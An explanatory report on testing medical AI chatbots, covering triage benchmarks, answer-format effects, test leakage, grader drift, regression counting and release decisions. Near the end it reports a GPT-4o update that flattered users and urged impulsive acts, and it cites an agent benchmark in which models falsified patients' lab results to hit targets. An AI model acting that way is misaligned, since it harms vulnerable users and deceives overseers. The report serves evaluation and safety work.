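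Product rankings also vary from test to test, which makes it harder for buyers to choose. On NOHARM, clinical tools that look up medical references before answering beat the general-purpose models. Researchers at NYU Langone found the reverse on other tests, where GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. A hospital should give most weight to the test whose cases are most like its own. NOHARM's cases are puzzling but rarely urgent outpatient problems described by doctors, so it is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to a frightened parent with an urgent question.

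### Testing the finished product

NOHARM mostly tests models through a programming interface. Wu and colleagues also typed some of the cases into clinical products by hand. Whenever they had both results for a system, it scored lower in the product than through the interface. The tests were on different dates, so an update may explain part of the gap.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a product as the public receives it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. The team, mostly from Mount Sinai in New York, typed cases into its website from 9 to 11 January, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

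The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of these 60 vignettes 16 times, for 960 conversations in total, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether somebody had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already decided the right answers, and for half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

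In cases with only one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was more accurate in the middle of the urgency scale than at either end. It chose correctly in 93% of the cases that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within two days. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), it undertriaged the patient by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It also overtriaged 65% of the cases that needed only rest at home, usually by suggesting an appointment, but it sent none of them to an emergency department.

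The 64 emergency responses came from just four vignettes covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one answer, the chatbot correctly noted that rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of respiratory failure, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right.

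The results on suicide were more troubling. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line number when a user may be suicidal. The team tested 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared for only four. In one vignette, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 conversations when he described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when he added that his blood tests were normal. It was also more likely to appear for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

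#### The dispute over the 52%

OpenAI objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions and had so far offered it to few people, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

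The journal's reviewers had raised related concerns in the study's *Peer Review File*. One thought the prompts did not resemble what a real patient would write and that making the product choose a letter could hide a more careful answer. The same reviewer noted that if changing the patient's race, sex and other details barely affected the advice, the team had not really tested the product 960 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy, complete vignettes were if anything an easy test, and that vaguer messages from real patients were unlikely to produce better results.

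Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University in Sydney tested that argument in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original wording and a version rewritten to sound like a patient, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. The table shows how much the results depended on that choice.

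| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The undertriage rate tripled between the first row and the third, although the facts of the cases were identical. In the written answers, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go straight to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Automated graders had to turn this advice into one letter, and they chose C. A physician who reviewed 23 answers considered 20 safe. The physician also disagreed with the original study, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the asthma patient needed an emergency department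 at once and that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. Part of the 52% therefore reflects a disagreement among doctors.

Requiring a letter answer can also lower a model's score. On an asthma case the Sydney team wrote, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

These results show that 52% is a poor estimate of the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss among real users. They do not show that the product is safe, because the Sydney team could not test it: OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. The format cannot explain the crisis banner's failures, since the instructions were the same whether or not the patient mentioned his blood tests.

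Format can reverse a comparison between two models. With the original wording and a letter answer, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3 Instant, at 80.8% against 81.7%. With the patient's words and a written answer, GPT-5.4 scored 81.7% and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 74.2%. A developer could choose the format that favours its new version, perhaps without realising it. Anyone running a triage test should use at least two formats and publish the results for each.

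A test that ends after a single message also penalises a model for asking a sensible question. In the Sydney experiment, 60% of the written answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A new version that asks about breathing before deciding may be safer than one that guesses, but will score lower. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model can ask its questions and receive the same information.

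Evaluations should also report results for emergencies separately. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of cases overall but 8% of high-risk cases. Grok 4.1 undertriaged 13.3% overall and 22% of high-risk cases. Each model gave only 50 responses to high-risk cases, so even the difference between 8% and 22% is only seven responses.

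### Trials with people

All the tests so far assess the chatbot's answer, not what patients make of it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received one or two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a student develops a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge.

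When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. The group without a chatbot was just as good at choosing what to do and better at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. They often lacked the necessary facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Participants then dropped many of the correct suggestions and named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar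 words, and the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues tested having a language model play the patient, which could spare developers the expense of recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did little to predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Exam results were no better at predicting how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

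The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions and state their conclusions more clearly, so the 34.5% success rate can't be assumed to hold for people using ChatGPT today. The lesson that still applies is that people using a model can do worse than the model does alone.

The gap also appeared with a much newer model and far more expert users. In the spring of 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 101 American physicians to write plans for six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with GPT-5.4 still scored below the best models alone. They sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and often left its good advice out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own ideas, their plans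 would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's.

A developer could turn either study into a comparison of versions by randomly giving each participant the old or the new one. The developer might find that a large gain in the model's own score makes almost no difference to its users, or that a small change in wording, such as putting "Go to hospital now" in the first line, helps them a great deal.

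### A clinic study that could compare versions

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, during real care at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes as they worked. iAfrica reported that it showed green for no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a serious safety concern. Penda ran the study with OpenAI, which funded it and whose staff co-wrote the paper.

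According to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, researchers randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, then compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the care. OpenAI reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but error counts alone do not establish that. A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. iAfrica reported that two patients died during the study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

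The same design would work for two versions of the tool. The clinic would give half its clinicians the old version and half the new one, keep both versions unchanged until the trial ends, and have physicians review the visits without knowing which version was in use. The reviewers would count the errors that still occurred, and also the false alarms, because staff who see too many red warnings learn to ignore them. This trial is easier to defend ethically than one that withholds the tool from half the patients.

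A study comparing two versions would have to be large, because the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between having a tool and having none. Suppose clinicians make errors in 10% of visits with the old version and 9% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 27,000 visits, and more after accounting for similarities between visits with the same clinician. Penda's clinics handled more visits than that during the original study. A hospital group or a large online clinic could also run a study of this size, but probably not for every release.

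### How a test loses its value

A test that was informative last year may not be this year. The simplest reason is saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good versions from better ones. Licensing exams are saturated, and HealthBench Consensus may be too, since OpenAI's models have stayed around 95% on it. NOHARM is getting closer. The best system's severe-error rate is 2.9%, equivalent to about three of the 100 original cases, so the next version of that system has very little room to show an improvement.

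Leakage happens when test items and their answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall the answers instead of working them out. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To find out what cheating would look like, they gave one model the published answers in its instructions and trained another to memorise them. Both got nearly perfect scores on the public cases and did much worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed that pattern.

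Keeping test questions private offers only partial protection, because testing a model through a company's interface requires sending the questions to that company's computers. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools not to retain the questions. Auditors should do the same and write new cases from time to time.

Developers can also make a test less informative without seeing its items, by training a model on the preferences of the physicians who wrote the rubric. For example, the model might learn to end every answer with a list of warning signs because that satisfies many criteria. This would help some patients, but others would stop reading before they reached the one sign that applied to them. A model could raise its NOHARM score in a similar way by recommending more actions, since most severe errors are omissions. The scoring does deduct points for harmful additions,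 and a penalty for length barely changed the ranking of today's models, but a future version trained specifically to do well on NOHARM might still gain from listing more actions.

Automated graders may share the blind spots of the models they grade, especially if both come from the same company. If a model wrongly says a drug is safe in pregnancy and its grader makes the same mistake, the error won't lower the model's score. Wu and colleagues tried graders from different companies, and OpenAI's models still ranked highest with graders from Anthropic and Google. But their list of possible actions also came from language models, eight in all. If all eight missed an important step and no physician noticed, the rubric could omit it, and no model would lose points for leaving it out.

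How much graders agree depends heavily on the question. NOHARM's grader decides whether a plan includes a particular action, and it agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The kappa scores were 0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement is far lower when graders give an overall mark. *No-Harm-Jury* cites research in which different language models showed practically no agreement on absolute scores, about 0.04 on a similar scale. Even when a single grader scores both versions, physicians should read a sample of answers from each, including some that the grader passed.

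Finally, the reference answers may be wrong. Cortico checked its rules for MedSafe-Dx on 250 new cases, and they failed three of the criteria it had set beforehand. It removed the group of cases that caused most of the problems and tested the rules on another 250, where they met five of six criteria. Few test makers publish failures like this, and a buyer should place a little more trust in those who do.

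### The weakest test that will do

The table lists the least demanding test that could support each kind of claim. For each test, the tester must put both versions through the same procedure.

| Claim about the new version | Weakest test that could support it | Common evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| It knows more medicine | Exam questions written after both versions finished training | A higher score on an old, public exam |
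| It makes fewer dangerous recommendations | Cases with physician-rated harms, including omissions, such as NOHARM | A higher total on HealthBench |
| It misses fewer emergencies | Vignettes covering many kinds of emergency, in at least two answer formats, with overtriage reported | Overall triage accuracy |
| Its crisis messages are more reliable | Repeated conversations with the finished product, with small changes in what the user mentions | Tests of the model through a programming interface |
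| It makes fewer errors in everyday use | Production monitoring with a similar mix of questions and a known miss rate for each version | A percentage fall without the rates before and after |
| It helps people choose the right care | A randomised trial in which people use one version or the other on written scenarios | The model's own score, or simulated patients |
| It helps clinicians make fewer mistakes with patients | A randomised study in working clinics, with reviewers who do not know which version was in use | Physicians' opinions of how helpful it is |
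| Patients come to less harm | A randomised trial that follows patients' health | Fewer errors in the clinicians' notes |

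## Comparing two versions and finding new failures

In regression testing, software engineers rerun a program's old tests after every change, because a repair in one place often breaks something elsewhere. For a chatbot, this means giving both versions the same cases and looking for new failures, which are cases that the old version handled safely and the new one does not.

An average score can hide new failures, because it reflects only the balance:

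change in number of unsafe cases = new failures − cases fixed

If an update fixes 40 cases and adds 40 new failures, the average score stays the same. This is true even if the old version's 40 errors were telling people with colds to go to hospital and the new version's are telling people with strokes to stay at home.

### How researchers came to count new failures

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors, so she acts on the new version's wrong predictions.

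The researchers tested the idea with a computer game. Paid workers sorted objects with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time, and they could accept the advice or pay for the right answer. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new errors, but if it did, they did worse than with no update. The game was very different from clinical work, but a triage nurse who has stopped double-checking a chatbot's advice on asthma could miss new errors in the same way.

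*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) called new failures "negative flips" and showed that they appear even when the design stays the same. The Amazon team compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore add new failures on about 5.2% of images and fix about as many. In another experiment, training the new network to imitate the old one, especially where the old one was right, cut new failures from 6.4% of images to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found new failures throughout a standard set of language tests.

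*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) studied models that a supplier can change without telling its customers. It tested how well five OpenAI models labelled online comments as toxic or not, and treated each move from an older model to a newer one as an update. On average, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In one of the two datasets, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the cases but 90% of the new failures, so the overall figure greatly understated how much worse the models did on the cases that mattered most. The effect of an update also depended on how the prompt was worded. One update lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with one prompt and raised it by about four points with another.

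Apple's *MUSCLE* project (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) tried to prevent new failures in language models by adding a small trained component to the new model. The component kept the new model close to the old one where it would otherwise go wrong, which reduced new failures by up to 40%. The researchers also argued that when a new version can't correct the old one's mistakes, it should repeat them, because users have learned to work around them. That argument is weaker in medicine, because someone who asks about chest pain once has had no chance to learn the chatbot's mistakes.

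A difference between two scores may also be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate margins of error for test results, including results from groups of related questions. A margin of error on the average change shows whether the overall change is likely to be real, but large improvements on some questions and large declines on others can still produce a small, precisely measured average change.

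### New failures in recent updates

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts new failures in updates to small models that anyone can download. The table shows some of its results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions the old version got right | New failures |
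|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | GSM8K | +4.8 | 1,047 | 85 (8.1%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

On MMLU-Pro, Llama's accuracy barely changed, but the new version missed 277 questions that the old one had answered correctly, and corrected about 260 of the old one's errors. Even Gemma, which improved a great deal, lost almost a quarter of its earlier correct answers.

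Some of these losses probably occurred because the old version guessed right and the new one guessed wrong, since the models had to pick an option without working through the question. The rates were much lower on GSM8K, where the models wrote out their reasoning. The models are also far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, so nobody should expect 29% of a chatbot's safe medical answers to become unsafe after an update. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, that would show which answers had become wrong. None worked best across all tasks and updates, so a tester still has to run the cases.

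Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from luck by asking each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1, but by his measure, 11.0% of questions reliably improved and 10.3% reliably got worse. The new version improved in law, psychology and economics but got worse in physics. Asking each question only once missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it did show were noise.

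Cacioli's exact percentages are less certain than they look. Another analysis in his paper counts 591 changed Llama questions instead of about 425, probably because it used a different threshold. In both counts, about as many questions got better as got worse, which supports his main point. For a second update, from Qwen 2.5 to 3, the number of questions that got worse could be due to chance.

### The procedure

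1. Write the plan before seeing any answers from the new version. It should list the cases, the definition of an unsafe answer, the high-risk groups, the statistical tests and the largest worsening that would still count as "no worse". Otherwise a tester can search the results for a group that improved and report only that.
2. Record the exact versions and settings, and make sure that the old version will stay available until testing ends.
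3. Run both versions on the same cases with the same system prompt, reasoning setting, search tools and automated grader, alternating between versions so that a temporary fault affects both.
4. Repeat each case several times with each version.
5. Pair the results, so that each case has an old result and a new one.
6. Count the cases fixed and the new failures. Physicians should read all of them, along with a sample of unchanged cases, without knowing which version wrote which answer.
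7. Count again within each high-risk group.

Using the same system prompt for both versions can put the new one at a disadvantage if the prompt was tuned for the old one. But a hospital that plans to switch models without rewriting its prompt needs to know how the new version will behave with the old prompt. If the new version does badly, the hospital can tune the prompt and repeat the test on cases it did not use for tuning.

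#### Why the grader must stay the same

Updating an automated grader can also introduce new failures. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' verdicts on how well documents answered search queries with human verdicts. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of verdicts from right to wrong, and moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini did so for 28.0%. If testers graded the old chatbot with one version of a grader and the new chatbot with an updated version, they could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the chatbot.

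Even using the same grader for both versions produces false new failures. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as unsafe, at random. If both versions are truly safe on 920 cases, it will report about 18 false new failures and 18 false fixes. These errors roughly cancel out in the average score, but they could make up most of the list of new failures.

#### How to use repeated answers

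Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. If a version gives an unsafe answer to a vignette one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and ten runs have a 65% chance. Chance can also make a failure look new. If both versions fail on that vignette one time in ten and each is run once, there is a 9% probability that the old version's answer will be safe and the new version's unsafe. Comparing two runs of the old version shows how many apparent new failures to expect from chance alone.

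Testers must decide in advance how to combine repeated answers to the same vignette. Counting a vignette as unsafe if any of five answers is unsafe catches rare dangers, but the result depends heavily on chance. Using the majority is steadier, but a vignette that gets a dangerous answer one time in ten would almost always count as safe. A better method is to record the share of unsafe answers for each vignette, average the changes in those shares between versions, and separately report any emergency that produced even one unsafe answer.

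Repeated runs do not add cases, so five runs of 1,000 vignettes give 5,000 answers, but the sample size for comparing versions is still 1,000. The effective sample size is smaller if many vignettes are variants of one story, as with the 1,100 tasks in NOHARM. When questions are related in this way, *Can LLMs Recover Visual Evidence Lost to Token Compression?* (2026), which compares image-reading models, recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related questions rather than single ones.

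### Working through an example

Suppose testers run 1,000 unrelated vignettes on both versions and classify each version as safe or unsafe on each vignette. The old version is unsafe on 60. The new version fixes 30 of these but fails on 18 that the old one handled safely, so it is unsafe on 48.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 922 | 18 | 940 |
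| Old version unsafe | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 952 | 48 | 1,000 |

The developer could truthfully announce a 20% fall in unsafe results. The table also gives the new-failure rate, which has two definitions:

new-failure rate = new failures ÷ all cases = 18 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8%

new-failure rate among previously safe cases = 18 ÷ 940 = 1.9%

Yan and colleagues calculated the rate of new failures over all cases, while Sheng and Lu calculated it over only the cases the old version got right. The two rates are close in our example because the old version was nearly always safe, but for Llama on MMLU-Pro they would be 9.2% and 29.1%. Yu and colleagues describe their 28.0% as a share of previously correct verdicts, but it matches their accuracy figures only if it is a share of all verdicts. Bansal and colleagues instead reported a "compatibility score", the share of previously correct cases that stay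 correct, which is 98.1% in our example.

#### Is the new version better?

The exact McNemar test, which OpenAI also uses to compare versions, looks only at the 48 vignettes whose result changed. If the versions were equally safe, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

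p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)] ÷ 2^m

Here m is the number of changed cases, k is the smaller of the two counts, and C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from m. (If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1.) With m = 48 and k = 18, p is about 0.11, so two equally safe versions would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant, so this test doesn't show that the new version is safer. If the true rates were the ones in the table, researchers would need roughly 2,600 vignettes for an 80% chance of a significant result.

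A confidence interval is more useful, because it gives a range of plausible sizes for the change. With b new failures, f cases fixed and N cases in all, the approximate 95% interval is:

(b − f) ÷ N ± 1.96 × √[b + f − (b − f)² ÷ N] ÷ N

In the example, the share of unsafe results fell by 1.2 points, plus or minus about 1.4, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 2.6 points to a rise of 0.2 points.

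Suppose the plan set a non-inferiority margin of one point, so that a rise of less than one point would still count as "no worse". The upper end of the interval, 0.2, is well below 1 but above 0, so the developer can say that the new version is not worse by more than one point, but not that it is better.

Pairing makes the interval narrower. If the testers had given each version its own random sample of 1,000 vignettes, the interval would run from about −3.2 to +0.8 points, because one sample might contain harder cases.

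In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) used paired intervals to compare old and new models from nine product families. They tested whether an AI agent would break safety, legal or ethical rules to meet a target, for example by altering patients' lab results to fill a clinical trial. Of the 40 scenarios, 19 were about healthcare and drug research. The rate of serious rule-breaking fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the nine intervals excluded zero, both for increases. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2%. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 55.6% to 43.8%, but the interval ran from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 2.3.

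#### What happened to the emergencies

Of the 1,000 vignettes, 50 were emergencies. Among these, the new version fixed one failure and added five, so unsafe results rose by four, or eight percentage points. The McNemar test gives p = 2 × (1 + 6) ÷ 64, or about 0.22.

Reporting "no significant change in emergencies" would be true but falsely reassuring, because the test had little chance of finding a change. If only five results change, p cannot fall below 0.06 even if all five are new failures. With one emergency fixed, it would take eight new failures to bring p below 0.05. The confidence interval, which is rough with so few changes, runs from a one-point fall in the failure rate to a 17-point rise. These results give some reason to think the new version is worse in emergencies, and they do not rule out an increase of more than one point in its failure rate.

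The overall improvement came entirely from the other 950 vignettes, where the new version fixed 29 failures and added 13 (p of about 0.02). The new version may be safer for most people but more dangerous in emergencies. Physicians would read the five new failures among the emergencies. If all five involved breathing problems, the testers could write 50 new vignettes about them and run both versions again. Including roughly 150 emergencies from the start would have given the testers an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures this large.

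### When a test finds no failures

Suppose instead that the new version had handled all 50 emergencies safely. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the "rule of three".

- No failures in 50 cases puts the 95% upper limit near 6%.
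- No failures in 300 cases puts it near 1%.
- No failures in 3,000 cases puts it near 0.1%.

The same rule applies to new failures. If none of the responses to 50 emergencies had become unsafe, the new-failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no serious violations in Li and colleagues' test, and they put the upper limit on its true violation rate at 8.8%. They ran each of the 40 scenarios with two sets of instructions, but used n = 40 because the two runs of a scenario were not independent. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% for 40 cases. Their figure is higher because they left only a 2.5% chance of the true rate being above the limit, instead of 5%.

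Counting repeats as separate cases can make the upper limit on the failure rate far too low. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on four textbook emergencies. With n = 128, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 2.3%. But n is four when estimating the share of emergency types that the product mishandles. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53%.

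### Setting the margin

Choosing a non-inferiority margin means deciding how much extra harm to risk in exchange for the new version's other benefits. In the example, a margin of one percentage point would allow the unsafe rate to rise from 6% to 7%, a relative increase of a sixth, or ten more unsafe answers per 1,000. A hospital could start from the number of people affected. If patients ask its chatbot 2,000 medical questions a month, a one-point margin could mean 20 more unsafe answers a month, and clinicians can discuss whether that is acceptable.

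A stricter margin makes testing more expensive because it requires more vignettes. If the two versions are truly equal and 4.8% of cases change, as in the example, it takes roughly 3,800 vignettes to have an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point worsening. A margin of half a point would take about four times as many. A margin of zero would require proof that the new version is better, which would block an update that was equally safe but faster or cheaper. Cost can justify testing fewer things, but not accepting more harm. A developer that can afford only 500 vignettes should report the interval it got rather than choose a margin wide enough to pass.

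Small increases in the unsafe rate can add up when testers apply a margin to each release. Under a one-point margin, a version whose true unsafe rate is 0.8 points higher than the last version's still counts as "no worse". Five such releases would raise the rate by four points, in about a year at OpenAI's recent pace. Testers can prevent this by also comparing every new version with a fixed baseline, such as the version the hospital originally approved.

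A margin of one point is hardly testable for emergencies, because if 12% of results changed, as in the example, the test would need more than 9,000 emergency vignettes. A limit on the number of new failures is more practical. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trained new models to keep the new-failure rate at zero or below a fixed limit, and testers could set such a limit too. A limit of zero, though simple and appealing to anyone who imagines being the patient, would reject a version that fixed 30 dangerous cases and added one. Rejecting that version would leave 29 more cases unsafe. If the model's answers vary randomly, even an unchanged version might fail. It makes more sense to require a physician to review any new failure in an emergency before release.

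### Weighting severe harms

The McNemar test treats every unsafe result alike, however severe, but severe failures can be given more weight. In the example, suppose each emergency failure counts as w ordinary failures. The new failures then add up to 5w + 13 and the fixes to w + 29, which are equal when w is 4. If an emergency failure is more than four times as bad as an ordinary one, the new version is worse on these results, despite its 20% fall in unsafe results. With a weight of 10, for example, the new failures come to 63 and the fixes to 39.

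Nobody can say whether the right weight is 3 or 30, and a developer could choose one that favours its product. Weighted totals are also less certain than unweighted ones because they depend heavily on a few severe cases. The developer can avoid choosing a weight by finding the one at which the verdict changes, as above, and publishing it. Readers can then decide whether the right weight is higher or lower.

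Severity scores can also lead to a different conclusion from simple counts. Li and colleagues rated each run from 0 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as serious. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, serious cases clearly increased, but the rise in the average score, from 0.39 to 0.71, could have been due to chance. From GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1, two versions of another model, the average score clearly fell, from 1.96 to 0.92, but the fall in serious cases, from 30.4% to 25.0%, could have been due to chance. A developer that reports only one measure could make either update look better or worse, so the plan should name the main measure and the results should include both.

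### Testing many groups

A tester may want separate results for children, pregnant women, older people, emergencies, drug doses, suicide risk and several languages. If the two versions are equally safe in all of ten independent groups, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 can still be as high as 40%. A developer could then announce that the new version is "significantly safer for pregnant women" when the difference arose by chance.

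The Holm correction reduces the risk of false positives when several comparisons are tested. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026) used it when comparing programs that read patients' descriptions and chose a type of doctor. One of its four comparisons had a p-value of 0.035, which looked significant until the correction raised it to 0.104.

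The correction also makes real harm harder to detect, which is a serious drawback for safety. If a new version really is worse for pregnant women, adding nine other groups to the analysis could make that result non-significant. A developer could even add groups for that purpose. It is reasonable to demand more proof of a benefit than of a possible danger, so testers should correct the p-values behind any claim of improvement, but investigate a possible decline in a high-risk group whether or not it is significant. Physicians will spend time on some false alarms as a result.

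For very small groups, the report can give plain counts instead of a significance test, such as "1 fixed, 5 new failures, out of 50", and describe each new failure. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives no significance results for its smaller tests because the McNemar test is unreliable with so few cases. That is sensible in a paper about reasoning, but a safety report that left out every small group might leave out the emergencies.

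## Deciding on release when some safety scores fall

Few new versions improve on every score, so at most releases the developer has to decide what to do about a decline. It can hold the version back, release it with a safeguard that covers the weakness, or accept the decline. OpenAI's updates since 2025 include examples of each, and the clearest involve people in mental distress, for whom one bad reply can do serious harm.

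### The update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, pleasing users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. If a man wrote that he had stopped taking his antipsychotic medication and felt wonderful, it might congratulate him. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

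The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then had evidence from several kinds of test:

- Its offline tests, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
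- Its safety tests were the ones that could block a launch. They dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.
- In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.

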